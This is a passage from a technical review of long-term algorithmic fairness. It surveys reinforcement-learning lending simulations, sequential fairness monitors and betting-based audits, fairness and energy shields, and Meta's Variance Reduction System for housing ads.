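| Epidemic | Vaccinate one person in a social network, or nobody | Vaccinations per new infection |
| Incidents | Divide 30 units of attention among five sites | Share of incidents discovered |

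None of these tests concerns statistical parity. The lending simulation uses equal opportunity, accumulated over time. ELBERT-PO could be adapted to statistical parity by including all applicants in the denominator, but the experiments don't show how well that would work.

The three competing methods also used PPO. G-PPO maximised reward without accounting for fairness. R-PPO subtracted a penalty from each step's reward, based on the gap accumulated so far. A-PPO, which Yu and colleagues developed in 2022, discouraged decisions that would widen the gap at the next step.

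In the lending simulation, ELBERT-PO reduced the gap to 2 points. This was 87.5% below G-PPO's gap, which must therefore have been about 16 points, and more than 75% below the gaps of R-PPO and A-PPO. In the epidemic simulation, ELBERT-PO had a gap of 0.01 and matched G-PPO's reward. R-PPO had the same gap but a much lower reward. In the incident simulation, ELBERT-PO had the smallest gap and the highest reward.

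The epidemic and incident results are less impressive than they look, because Xu and colleagues had made both simulations harder. In the original epidemic simulation, R-PPO and A-PPO had almost the same low gap as ELBERT-PO. In the original incident simulation, even G-PPO had a gap of only about 5 points, and the other methods did about equally well. Xu and colleagues reasonably concluded that the original simulations were too easy to show differences between the methods. But the advantage of ELBERT-PO also depends on the environment, and a simpler method may be enough in some environments.

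The lending gap closed in a more troubling way. ELBERT-PO approved more creditworthy members of the disadvantaged group, but the number of creditworthy members also fell. That number is the denominator of the approval rate, so the rate rises when it shrinks, even if approvals stay the same. If a bank approves 40 of 80 creditworthy women, the rate is 50%, and if 20 of the others stop being creditworthy, it rises to 67% without any extra loans. Xu and colleagues describe the fall in their simulation as mild and the rise in approvals as large. They also show how to add a reward for keeping the denominator from shrinking, but they did not use it in these experiments.

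### Parity at every step, and different causal paths

A designer can instead require parity at each step and let the program plan ahead within that limit. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, maximise the bank's total reward over $H$ steps, subject to

$$P(\text{accept a man at step } h) = P(\text{accept a woman at step } h) \quad \text{for every } h.$$

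The program may take a loss at one step if this leads to better applicants later. Earlier work on such constraints considered banks that maximised profit at each step separately.

In the main version of the model, the same people return at every step, so neither group changes in size. The composition effect is therefore zero, and parity at every step produces cumulative parity, apart from random variation.

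The program has to learn how people respond to its decisions. It allows a larger parity gap at first and a smaller one as data accumulate. It also gives everybody some chance of acceptance, which can be as low as 10% after 1,000 *episodes* (complete runs of $H$ steps). Deng and colleagues prove that the average gap eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to $k^{-1/3}$ after $k$ episodes, so halving it takes about eight times as many episodes. The bank's shortfall in reward shrinks at the same rate.

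Deng and colleagues tested the method on a simulation with eight steps and five levels of credit score, based on US credit data. For a given reward, it achieved smaller gaps than a program that was only penalized for unfairness. The simulated bank had an unusually strong incentive to discriminate. At the same credit score, it earned nine times as much from a repaid loan to one group as to the other, and lost only a ninth as much from a default. The simulation is therefore a demanding test of the constraint, though it doesn't represent an ordinary lender well. They also acknowledge that their constraints don't solve the problem that Liu and colleagues raised about the groups' long-term well-being.

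Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, distinguish short-term from long-term fairness by the paths through which a trait such as sex affects a decision, such as whether a bank grants a loan. The short-term effect arises within one step if the bank uses sex itself, or a stand-in for sex that it can't justify using. The long-term effect operates through earlier steps, as when women start with lower scores, receive fewer loans, and so have fewer chances to raise their scores before a later application. Hu and Zhang train a model to make accurate decisions while keeping the short-term effect below one limit at every step and the long-term effect below a separate limit at a chosen future step.

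A bank that ignores sex and every stand-in for it has no short-term effect, but it can have a large long-term one. It can also have a parity gap at every step if men and women have different scores. Trying to offset women's lower scores by treating men and women with the same score differently creates a short-term effect. Hu and Zhang constrain both effects because they acknowledge this possible trade-off.

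In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, the method could maintain long-term fairness over several steps, while fairness deteriorated under an unconstrained model or one with only static constraints. The method requires a causal graph, which shows which variables affect which others, and a judgment about which influences are legitimate. Unlike cumulative parity, its long-term measure covers only decisions at one future step, so it doesn't count refusals at earlier steps.

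### What equal acceptance totals leave out

Cumulative parity can hold while the groups' qualifications move apart. In the lending example with a 90% acceptance rate, suppose 100 men also apply, each with a 90% chance of repaying. The bank accepts 90 men and 90 women, so the cumulative gap is zero. After one round, the men's average score rises by 47 points and the women's falls by 4.5. If the bank keeps accepting equal shares of men and women, the cumulative gap stays at zero however far apart the scores become.

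Both measures can also miss the effect of people who stop applying. Suppose 100 men and 50 women apply each week, and the bank accepts half of each group. Then refusals or bad experiences discourage women, and only 10 a week apply. If the bank accepts five of them and still accepts 50 men, the weekly and cumulative gaps both remain zero, even though loans to women have fallen by 80%. An auditor who also tracked the number of applicants would notice the fall, but would still have to find out what caused it.

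The simulations provide little evidence about this problem because they tend to hold participation fixed. In Xu and colleagues' lending simulation, for instance, each new applicant is equally likely to come from either group, regardless of how the bank has treated the groups before.

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure the change in qualifications directly. Their policy is fair if members of both groups can expect the same total gain in qualifications. They divide any difference in gains into three parts by comparing the bank with an imaginary one that refuses everybody:

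- The *direct* part is what loans add to qualifications at the time of each decision.
- The *delayed* part arises because earlier decisions have moved people to different scores, from which they would gain or lose different amounts even without another loan.
- The *spurious* part is the difference that would exist if the bank refused everybody, for example because one group's scores were already rising faster.

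Lear and Zhang trained programs to equalise the gains in three versions of a lending simulation, with repayment probabilities estimated from real loan data. These programs had smaller differences in gains than three competitors, which is unsurprising because the competitors had other targets. The direct part changed more during training than the delayed part. The bank can immediately change who gets a loan, but it has less control over what happens to borrowers afterwards.

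Equal gains don't close an existing gap. If women start 50 points behind and everyone gains 20, women are still 50 points behind. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a second version that also counts the initial difference. In their simulations, this version brought the groups' score distributions closer together than the competing methods did.

### When the bank sees outcomes only for people it accepts

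Measuring qualifications is harder than measuring acceptance rates, because a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show how badly these missing outcomes can distort the gap that a program designed for equal opportunity is meant to reduce. If the program uses data only on people it accepted, the acceptance rate among the creditworthy is 100% in both groups, so the measured gap is always zero.

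The SELLF method trains a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. These predictions are unreliable if the refused applicants are very different from anyone the bank has accepted, so SELLF also discourages policies that separate accepted from refused applicants too sharply. In practice, the bank accepts some risky applicants partly to learn about them.

The researchers compared programs in a simulation with ten credit-score levels, where a repayment moves the borrower up one level and a default moves them down one. Each bank started with 1,000 units of money:

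| Program | Information about refused applicants | True equal-opportunity gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | None | 38 points | 625 |
| ELBERT | None | 30 points | 630 |
| A-PPO | True outcomes | 5 points | 157 |
| SELLF | Predicted outcomes | 3 points | 246 |

ELBERT's gap was 30 points, compared with 2 points in Xu and colleagues' own test. The simulations differ, so the comparison is inexact, but the missing outcomes are a good explanation, because without them the gap ELBERT was meant to reduce always appeared to be zero. SELLF came close to equal opportunity but earned only 39% as much as ELBERT.

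Valdrighi and colleagues leave statistical parity out of the study because a bank can measure it without knowing any outcomes. But an auditor can't use it to tell whether groups' qualifications are diverging while their acceptance rates stay equal. In a simulation of admission to an exam preparation course, the researchers measured the gap in qualifications directly. It averaged 15 points under the reward-only program and 12 under both SELLF and the program that had complete outcome data. Even with complete data, the program could do little about differences that existed at the start.

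### What fairness costs over one step and many

Jabbari and Wang define the *price of fairness* as the share of the best possible profit that a bank gives up to satisfy a fairness rule. If the bank could earn 100 without the rule and 80 with it, the price is 20%. Their rule requires the two groups' average scores to differ by no more than a tolerance after the bank has made its decisions, so the rule concerns qualifications rather than acceptance rates.

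The price can provably approach 100% over a single step as the tolerance approaches zero, even if the groups start with almost identical score distributions. This is a worst-case result, so a typical bank might pay much less.

If a bank keeps lending to everyone whose score is expected to rise, most of these people eventually reach the highest score. The bank loses money on some of them at first but then earns the maximum profit from them indefinitely, so over many steps the early losses can become very small compared with its total profit.

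The proof needs strong assumptions. In the version where scores change after every loan, the people the bank selects must almost never default, and each success must cut their chance of failure to a third or less. The bank also never lends to people whose loans would, on average, lose money and lower their scores. Because these people's scores stay the same, the tolerance must be large enough to allow for the differences they cause. If more of them are women, a parity gap could persist, with women accepted at a lower rate, even while the fairness rule is satisfied.

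Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 steps, without the proof's assumption about how quickly failure becomes less likely. The investment policy reduced the gap in average scores and earned more than a policy that maximised short-term profit and two policies with fairness constraints. This suggests that the general idea doesn't depend on every detail of the proof, although the population was artificial.

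In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues ask when a fairer policy would eventually be better for the bank too. The bank chooses a *fairness weight* from 0 (only its own losses matter) to 1 (only fairness matters). On existing data, a higher weight can never reduce the bank's losses. But the policy also changes applicants' scores, and the researchers compare the policies again on the resulting populations.

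A fairer policy can do better in this second comparison because of applicants near the bank's break-even point. Lending to them costs the bank almost nothing on average. Those who repay become profitable customers, and the bank can refuse defaulters who apply again. If lending to a borderline applicant therefore leaves the bank better off in the future than refusing, some higher fairness weight is at least as good for both sides as a weight near zero, and better for one of them.

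This result holds for a rule that reduces the rejection rate of the worse-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate. Under statistical parity, the result needs extra conditions, because a bank can also achieve parity by refusing more people from the better-off group. The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants based on US credit scores, 88% white and 12% Black. Under the rule that protects the worse-off group, the threshold for white applicants stayed near 600, and moderate fairness weights reduced the bank's later losses. Under statistical parity, the threshold for white applicants rose to 700 at a weight of about 0.4. The losses from refusing creditworthy white applicants outweighed the gains from lending to more Black applicants, and the bank's later losses were lowest when it ignored fairness.

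One of the study's simulations also shows that accuracy can be a misleading way to judge such policies. In this simulation, repayment never raised a score and default lowered it by 150 points. As the fairness weight rose from zero, the bank accepted more Black applicants who then defaulted, and their average chance of repaying future loans fell. The bank's measured accuracy improved because it could now correctly refuse more of these applicants. A measure based on profit from accepted loans did not improve.

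### How much depends on the assumed dynamics

Liu and colleagues assumed that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged. In the simulations of white and Black applicants just described, a refusal lowers it by 50 points. This single assumption can reverse the effect of a parity rule. The table shows how likely an applicant has to be to repay before a loan is better for their expected score than a refusal, if a default costs 150 points:

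| Points gained by repaying | Refusal costs nothing | Refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 80% | 53% |
| 75 | 67% | 44% |
| 150 | 50% | 33% |

In the earlier example with 100 women, repaying raised a woman's score by 75 points and a refusal left it unchanged. Women's average score fell by 4.5 points at an acceptance rate of 90% and rose by 10.5 without a parity rule. If each refusal instead lowers the score by 50 points, the average falls by 9.5 points at the 90% rate and by 29.5 without the rule. The 90% rate changes from the most harmful version of the rule in the table to the most helpful, although the applicants and the bank's decisions are the same.

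Valdrighi and colleagues varied the reward for repayment while keeping the other score changes fixed. When a repayment earned 37.5 points, fairness weights below about 0.09 were worse choices than some higher weight. This cutoff rose to about 0.27 when a repayment earned 150 points. The study covers only one round of score changes, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would grow or fade in later rounds.

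Several of these models, including those of Jabbari and Wang and of Valdrighi and colleagues, also assume that people with a given score always have the same chance of repaying. Concept drift, such as a recession that makes every borrower riskier, would break this assumption. The credit data behind many of the simulations relate people's scores to whether they later fell behind on payments, but don't show how a loan or a refusal would have changed those scores. The researchers therefore had to choose the size of these changes, which largely determines whether a parity rule helps or harms.

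## Monitoring and enforcing parity while a system runs

A researcher can run a simulated bank many times, but an auditor of a real bank sees a single record that grows by one decision at a time. A *monitor* is a program that tracks this record and estimates how fair the bank is, which requires working out how much the decisions so far reveal about the rule behind them. An enforcer, or *shield*, can also change the decisions, so its designer has to choose when it should overrule that rule.

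### Three quantities in a sequence of coin tosses

*Algorithmic Fairness* reduces the problem to coin tosses. Suppose an advertising platform shows each visitor an advertisement from company A (heads) or company B (tails), and both companies have paid the same amount. For visitor $t$, the platform tosses a coin whose probability of heads is $p_t$. This probability is the coin's *bias*, so a bias of 50% is fair. The outcome $x_t$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After $t$ visitors, an auditor might ask about any of three quantities:

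| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | $(x_1 + \dots + x_t)/t$ | Share of visitors who saw A's advertisement |
| Average bias | $(p_1 + \dots + p_t)/t$ | Average chance that the platform gave A |
| Current bias | $p_t$ | Chance that the platform gives A now |

If the platform uses an 80% coin for 50 visitors and a 20% coin for the next 50, the average bias is 50% and the current bias is 20%. The average outcome will be near 50%, but chance may make it 46% or 53%.

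Modeling a bank that decides on men and women takes two coins, one for each group. The cumulative gap is the difference between the coins' average outcomes. Short-term parity tries to measure the difference between their current biases, without the chance variation of a single week.

The auditor can calculate the average outcome exactly by keeping a running count of heads and tosses, however the platform chooses its coins. The other two quantities are harder to determine because the auditor sees the results of the tosses but not the coins' biases. A record of 50 heads and 50 tails could come from a fair coin, or from a platform that fixed every result in advance by using coins with biases of 0% and 100%.

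The auditor also cannot predict the long-run average without assumptions. Suppose the first 1,000 visitors all see B's advertisement. The platform may continue this way forever, leaving A's share at zero, or it may switch permanently to A's advertisement, so that A's share approaches 100%. The first 1,000 records are identical in both cases, so no monitor can tell at that point which will happen.

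If the auditor can assume that the platform always uses the same coin, the average outcome is a good estimate of its bias. *Algorithmic Fairness* gives two formulas for the margin of error. With 95% confidence, they produce these margins:

| Tosses | Margin for one chosen moment | Margin for every moment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±28.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |

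*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a bank that lends to two groups to distinguish two kinds of monitor. A *pointwise sound* monitor has a 95% chance of being right at any given moment, but over an endless run it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. A *uniformly sound* monitor has a 95% chance of never being wrong, however long it runs. An auditor who watches continuously and acts on the first alarm needs a uniformly sound monitor, although its margin of error is wider.

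Both margins can be badly wrong if the coin changes. Suppose the platform switches between a 90% coin and a 10% coin, but very rarely. In the long run, A gets half the visitors. A monitor that assumes a single coin may receive tosses from only the 90% coin for a long time and report a bias towards A with high confidence. To avoid this, a monitor for changing coins must be given an upper limit on the *mixing time*, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process. For a mixing time of 100 steps, the formula in *Algorithmic Fairness* gives a margin 30 times as wide as the one for a fixed coin at a chosen moment, so the same precision would take 900 times as many tosses.

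### Why an average moves slowly

If $R_t$ is the average outcome after $t$ tosses, the latest toss has changed it by

$$R_t - R_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - R_{t-1}}{t}.$$

Since $x_t$ and $R_{t-1}$ both lie between 0 and 1, the change is never more than $1/t$. The tenth toss can move the average by up to 10 percentage points, but the thousandth can move it by at most 0.1 points. The same limit applies to the average bias. The current bias can change by more, because the platform can switch coins at any time.

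A platform that has let an imbalance build up therefore needs time to remove it. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, it would take 167 tails in a row to bring the share of heads down to 60%. A fair coin would take much longer, because earlier results don't affect later ones. If 60 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the expected share after another 100 fair tosses is 55%, because the ten extra heads are spread over twice as many tosses.

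The limit of $1/t$ also allows a very simple enforcer, which produces heads whenever the average is at or below 50% and tails whenever it is above. The average then always stays within $1/t$ of 50%. But this enforcer ignores the platform's own choices and alternates between A and B. A useful shield has to control the average while leaving most of the platform's decisions unchanged.

### How often a fair rule looks unfair

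With a fair coin, the share of heads falls outside the range from 40% to 60% in 34% of runs of 10 tosses, and in 3.5% of runs of 100. Comparing two groups adds the chance variation of both. If a bank accepts every man and woman with a probability of 50%, the gap between their acceptance rates will exceed 10 points this often:

| Applicants per group | Chance of a gap above 10 points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
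| 50 | 27% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 500 | 0.1% |

An auditor may respond to such a gap by asking whether the rule is biased, which requires a test that separates bias from chance. The auditor may instead correct the gap whatever its cause, as a shield does.

### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

An auditor who keeps repeating a standard significance test will eventually conclude that a fair bank discriminates. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) offers a test that an auditor can check after every decision without this problem.

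Imagine a sceptic who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the bank is unfair. In each round the bank decides on one man and one woman. Before seeing the decisions, she chooses a stake $\lambda$, which is positive if she expects the bank to favour men and negative if she expects it to favour women. Her wealth is then multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda\,(\text{man's decision} - \text{woman's decision}),$$

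where an acceptance counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. With a stake of 0.4, her wealth grows by 40% if the bank accepts only the man, and shrinks by 40% if it accepts only the woman. If both get the same decision, nothing changes.

When men and women have the same chance of acceptance, the sceptic cannot expect a profit, whatever stakes she chooses. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of her wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check as often as she likes and declare the bank unfair as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system.

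If the bank accepts 50% of men and 30% of women, the best stake is 0.4. The sceptic's wealth then typically grows by about 4% per round and reaches 20 after roughly 73 rounds. If the bank instead accepts 46% of women, the gap is one fifth of the size and the best stake is 0.08. She then needs about 1,870 rounds to detect the gap, 26 times as many.

A real auditor would need somewhat longer, because she doesn't know the best stake in advance. Chugg and colleagues' program starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it according to earlier results. They prove that for a gap $\Delta$ and a false-alarm limit $\alpha$, the expected number of rounds is at most of the order of

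$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}.$$

They compared the betting test with a standard test on credit, census and insurance data, using models that violated equal opportunity. Repeating the standard test on each new batch without correction produced far too many false alarms. The uncorrected test sometimes detected unfairness sooner than the betting test, but only at settings where its false-alarm rate was very high. A correction that made the standard test stricter with each batch reduced the false alarms but delayed detection. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit and was almost always the fastest at a given false-alarm rate. The betting test also works for statistical parity, which compares two averages, as equal opportunity does.

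The test also works when acceptance rates change over time, in which case it checks whether the gap is zero in every round. Like a cumulative measure, it accumulates evidence over the whole stream, but it avoids the composition effect by comparing people from the same round. It avoids the effect less well if few women apply and the auditor has to pair each one with a man from an earlier week. The test is certain to detect a gap eventually only if the gap never shrinks back towards zero once it appears. If a bank discriminates for a month and then stops, the sceptic may not win enough in that time for the test to detect it.

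An auditor may also want to tolerate small gaps. Chugg and colleagues allow for this by splitting the sceptic's money between two games. In one, the sceptic bets that men are ahead by more than the tolerance, and in the other, that women are. The expected time to detect a gap depends on how far it exceeds the tolerance. A 4-point gap exceeds a 3-point tolerance by only 1 point, so the test needs at least 16 times as many rounds as with no tolerance.

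Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, met the same difficulty with a different test. Their auditor sends applications to a model one at a time until one of two explanations fits the answers sufficiently better than the other: that the gap is within the tolerance, or that it is larger. Unlike the betting test, which can only find a violation, this one can also find that the model complies. But the audit was often inconclusive within a realistic number of queries for models with gaps near the tolerance, and the stopping thresholds don't guarantee an exact limit on errors.

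### Fairness shields

Even a perfect test wouldn't stop a fair rule from producing a lopsided record. Cano and colleagues designed fairness shields to prevent this. For each applicant, a shield receives the person's group, a classifier's recommendation and the cost of changing that recommendation, then makes the final decision. It must keep the gap within a limit at a fixed *horizon*, say after 100 decisions, while minimizing the expected cost of its changes.

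The program that designs the shield works backwards from the horizon. Suppose one applicant is left, the bank has accepted 2 of 4 men and 1 of 3 women, and the limit is 20 points. The current gap of 17 points is within the limit, but accepting a man would raise it to 27 points, and refusing a woman would raise it to 25. The shield has to reverse either of these decisions and can leave the others alone. If men and women are equally likely to apply and the classifier accepts half of each, the chance that the shield has to intervene is 50%, so the expected cost at this point is half the cost of one change.

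Once the program knows the cost of every situation with one applicant left, it can calculate the cost with two left, and so on back to the start. If $v(s)$ is the expected cost from situation $s$, then

$$v(s) = \sum_x \theta(x)\,\min\{\,v(\text{keep}),\; v(\text{change}) + c\,\},$$

where $\theta(x)$ is the probability of each kind of applicant and recommendation, and $c$ is the cost of a change. At the horizon, $v$ is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it isn't, so the shield never chooses a path that ends in a violation.

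The shield uses only how many men and women have applied and how many of each the bank has accepted, not the order of past decisions. This makes the calculation feasible, because there are about $10^{60}$ possible sequences of 100 decisions on men and women but only about 4.6 million possible combinations of the four counts. Cano and colleagues' program computed a shield for 100 decisions in about a second.

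In their experiments, classifiers without a shield violated the limit on statistical parity in 44% of cases, while those with a shield never did. Chance may explain many of the violations, so the 44% doesn't show how often the classifiers were biased. The researchers used limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percentage points. A perfectly fair classifier that decided on 50 people from each group, with a 50% acceptance rate, would exceed these limits in about 26% of runs on average.

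The guarantee holds in every run, even if the designer's estimate of who will apply is wrong. A bad estimate only makes the shield intervene more than it needs to. But a very strict limit can force strange behaviour. Suppose the limit is below 1 percentage point, the horizon is 100 decisions and the first 99 applicants are men. If the last applicant is a woman, the acceptance rate for women will be either 0% or 100%. Because this could happen, the shield must accept all 99 men or refuse all of them.

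### Behaving well only until the horizon

A requirement that applies only at the horizon does not limit the gap before or after it. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, half of each in the first half of the run. The bank could accept all of the first 25 men and none of the first 25 women. If it then accepted 2 of the remaining men and 22 of the remaining women, the final gap would be 10 points. This would satisfy a shield's 10-point limit, although the gap was 100 points halfway through. A shield that minimises cost may also delay intervening, since later recommendations might close the gap without intervention.

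After the horizon the requirement ends, and the bank can return to favouring men. Cano and colleagues therefore also designed shields that check the full record at regular intervals. They compared three versions:

- *Static-Fair* reuses the same shield in every period. This keeps each period's gap within the limit, but the total can still exceed it. The guarantee covers the total if equal numbers of men and women apply in each period, in which case there is no composition effect.
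- *Static-BW* keeps both groups' acceptance rates within a fixed band, such as 45% to 55%. If a group's rate is in the band in every period, its pooled rate is too. With a band 10 points wide, the shield needs at least ten people from each group in a period, and it does nothing if there are fewer.
- *Dynamic* designs a new shield at the start of each period, taking the whole record into account.

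The researchers ran each version for ten periods of 50 decisions, with these results for statistical parity:

| Shield | Runs that met the conditions for the guarantee | Runs that stayed fair | Loss of accuracy with a 10-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% | 2.0 to 8.5 points |
| Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% | 6.0 to 11.9 points |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 0.5 to 2.1 points |

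Static-Fair did well even though its guarantee never applied. Dynamic did best, but it must recalculate while the system runs, and it can fail when one group is very small. Suppose a bank that limits the gap in acceptance rates to 5 points has accepted 1 of 2 women and 49 of 98 men. In the next period, the first 99 applicants are men, and one applicant is left. The shield has to keep the men's rate close to 50% in case the last applicant is also a man. If a woman applies instead, the women's rate becomes 33% or 67%, and either way the gap exceeds the limit.

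### How an energy shield works

Fairness shields leave decisions unchanged until the limit is at risk, and then reverse a decision with certainty. *Energy Shields for Fairness* replaces this abrupt intervention with a gradual push, inspired by a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

The designer sets a *running target* for company A's share, such as 40% to 60% after the first 100 visitors, and a narrower *limit target* for the long run, such as 50%. The designer also chooses an *energy function* $\zeta$, which is zero at a *pivot* and never decreases as the share moves away from the pivot in either direction.

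After each decision, the shield follows these steps:

1. It calculates company A's share of the advertisements so far.
2. If the share is above the pivot, it accepts any choice of B. If the platform chooses A, the shield changes this to B with probability $\zeta$.
3. If the share is at or below the pivot, it accepts any choice of A and changes a choice of B with probability $\zeta$.

Suppose the platform chooses A 65% of the time. The table shows the effect of one suitable energy function, with a pivot at 40%:

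| A's share so far | Chance that the shield reverses a choice of A | Chance that the next advertisement is A's |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 6% | 61% |
| 50% | 23% | 50% |
| 55% | 45% | 36% |
| 60% | 65% | 23% |

When A's share of the advertisements so far is below 50%, the probability that the next one is A's is higher than that share, so the share tends to rise. Above 50%, it tends to fall. The probability and the share are equal only at 50%, so the share settles there. The pivot has to be below 50% because the shield has no effect when the share is at the pivot.

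The general result concerns a platform that chooses A with probability $p$. The share converges to a target $\mu^*$, with probability 1, exactly when

$$\zeta(\mu^*) = \frac{p - \mu^*}{p} \;\text{ if } p \ge \mu^*, \qquad \zeta(\mu^*) = \frac{\mu^* - p}{1-p} \;\text{ if } p < \mu^*.$$

In the example, this gives 0.15/0.65, or 23%. The proof relies on each decision moving the average by at most $1/t$. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, so the shield's push can eventually overcome any starting imbalance. The random part of each move has a variance of at most about $1/t^2$, and the sum of these variances is finite, so chance can't keep driving the average away.

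In the long run, the shield changes a share $|p - \mu^*|$ of all decisions, which is 15% here. No shield could bring the average to 50% with fewer changes, because changing 15% of the decisions can move the average by at most 15 points.

For two groups, the shield monitors the cumulative parity gap instead. If the gap is above the pivot, the shield may change a man's acceptance to a refusal or a woman's refusal to an acceptance. If a bank accepts 50% of men and 30% of women, the shield must make each of these changes with probability 1/6 to bring the gap to zero. It then refuses a sixth of the men the bank would have accepted and accepts a sixth of the women it would have refused, so both groups have an acceptance rate of 41.7%. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the shield changes 10% of all decisions.

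A steeper energy function makes violations of the running target less frequent but interventions stronger. The designer therefore sets an acceptable probability of failure, and a program searches for the least steep function that stays within it.

### Comparing the shields

*Energy Shields for Fairness* compares the new shield with two of Cano and colleagues' periodic shields on three datasets: COMPAS, Adult and German Credit. The researchers used two protected characteristics in each dataset and trained classifiers in three ways, which gave 18 combinations. Each run had 500 decisions. The averages were:

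| | Energy shield | Static-Fair | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap after a third of the run | 4.3 points | 4.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Parity gap at the end | 2.6 points | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Decisions changed | 24.7 | 23.5 | 5.9 |

The energy shield finished closest to parity, with about as many interventions as Static-Fair. But while all three shields had to keep the gap within 15 points, only the energy shield also had a long-run target of at most 7.5 points. Dynamic comfortably met the 15-point limit on average while changing a quarter as many decisions. A fairer comparison would also have tested the older shields with a 7.5-point limit.

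A simpler experiment with the advertising example did compare the energy shield with the older shields. The platform chose A only 30% of the time, and the targets were 40% to 60% for the running share and 49% to 51% for its limit. The older shields tended to keep the share near the edge of the wider range when given that range as their target, and they intervened much more often than the energy shield when given the narrower one.

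The energy shield had the smallest final gap in 15 of the 18 combinations. In the other three, which used German Credit with gender as the protected characteristic, it had the largest. It changed about one decision or fewer in each of these 500-decision runs, and in one case the final gap was 9.5 points, above the long-run target. Perhaps the classifiers were close enough to parity that the program selected a very gentle energy function, which did little to correct imbalances that arose by chance.

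### Short runs, few groups and changing behaviour

The long-run guarantee says little about a run of 500 decisions. *Energy Shields for Fairness* also proves a limit on the probability of being outside the running target at a given time, but this limit is very loose. For the advertising platform, with a running target of 40% to 60% and a share that settles at 50%, it is

$$2\,e^{-t/3200}.$$

This bound exceeds 1, and so is uninformative, for about the first 2,200 decisions, and it falls to 5% only after about 11,800. For two groups of equal size and a 15-point limit on the gap, the corresponding formula is uninformative for almost 2,000 decisions, four times the length of the runs in the comparison. The program that designs the shield avoids much of this problem by calculating the exact probability for the early decisions and using the formula only for later ones. The exact calculation takes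 more computing time, and the designer must know how often each group applies and how often the classifier accepts its members.

Both papers tested their shields on only two groups. With five ethnic groups, for example, accepting one more person may reduce one gap in acceptance rates and widen another.

The guarantees also weaken when the classifier changes. If its acceptance probability is fixed but unknown, an energy shield can estimate it from the classifier's decisions and still converge. If the probability keeps changing in unknown ways, no shield that leaves the classifier any influence can guarantee convergence to a chosen point.

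The shield still guarantees that the long-run average will stay within a certain range, whatever the classifier does. For one of the steeper energy functions in the experiments, with its pivot at 50%, this range is about 43% to 57%. Even if the platform permanently switched to company B, A's share would not stay below 43% in the long run. For this, the shield would have to overrule the platform for 43% of visitors.

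Fairness shields have a related problem with feedback, because Cano and colleagues assume that the same mix of people keeps applying whatever the shield decides. If refusals discourage some people from returning, the shield can still keep the gap within its limit at the horizon, but it may no longer do so with the least interference. The researchers suggest that their method could account for this if the designer knew how applicants respond.

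## What has been observed in deployed systems

Researchers have mostly tested shields on stored data. In January 2023, Meta launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which does a similar job on live ads. It tracks which groups have seen an ad so far and adjusts who is likely to see it next.

Meta built its Variance Reduction System (VRS) under a 2022 legal settlement with the US Justice Department. The department had alleged that Meta's algorithms for delivering housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, in breach of fair-housing law. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054.

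### How the Variance Reduction System works

An advertiser chooses whom to target, for example people who live near a flat. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the ad's *eligible audience* is everyone who fits that choice and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* is the people who have seen this ad. Each display of an ad is an *impression*, so a person who sees it five times accounts for five impressions.

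VRS compares two shares for each group $g$. The *eligible ratio*, $e_g$, is the group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days. The *delivery ratio*, $d_g$, is its share of this ad's impressions so far. Meta combines the differences into one figure:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|.$$

Variance here, unlike in statistics, means the share of an ad's impressions that would have to go to another group for each group's share to match its share of eligible impressions. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but men receive 60% of the ad's impressions, the variance is 10%.

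A variance of zero is a form of statistical parity, with impressions in place of applicants. Suppose the men and the women in the eligible audience each received 100,000 ad impressions in total over the past 30 days, and that the housing ad made up 600 of the men's impressions and 400 of the women's. The men's rate is 0.6% and the women's is 0.4%. The parity gap is only 0.2 percentage points, because any single ad is a tiny part of what people see, but the men's rate is one and a half times the women's. The variance of 10% reflects that imbalance much better than the parity gap.

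Variance works less well for small groups. If a group accounts for 10% of the eligible impressions and never sees the ad, the variance can still be as low as 10%.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta makes the correction. Whenever a user could see an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. Each ad's score is the advertiser's bid times the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. VRS raises or lowers the bid. A machine-learning model determines the direction from the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user. The model doesn't receive the user's sex or race.

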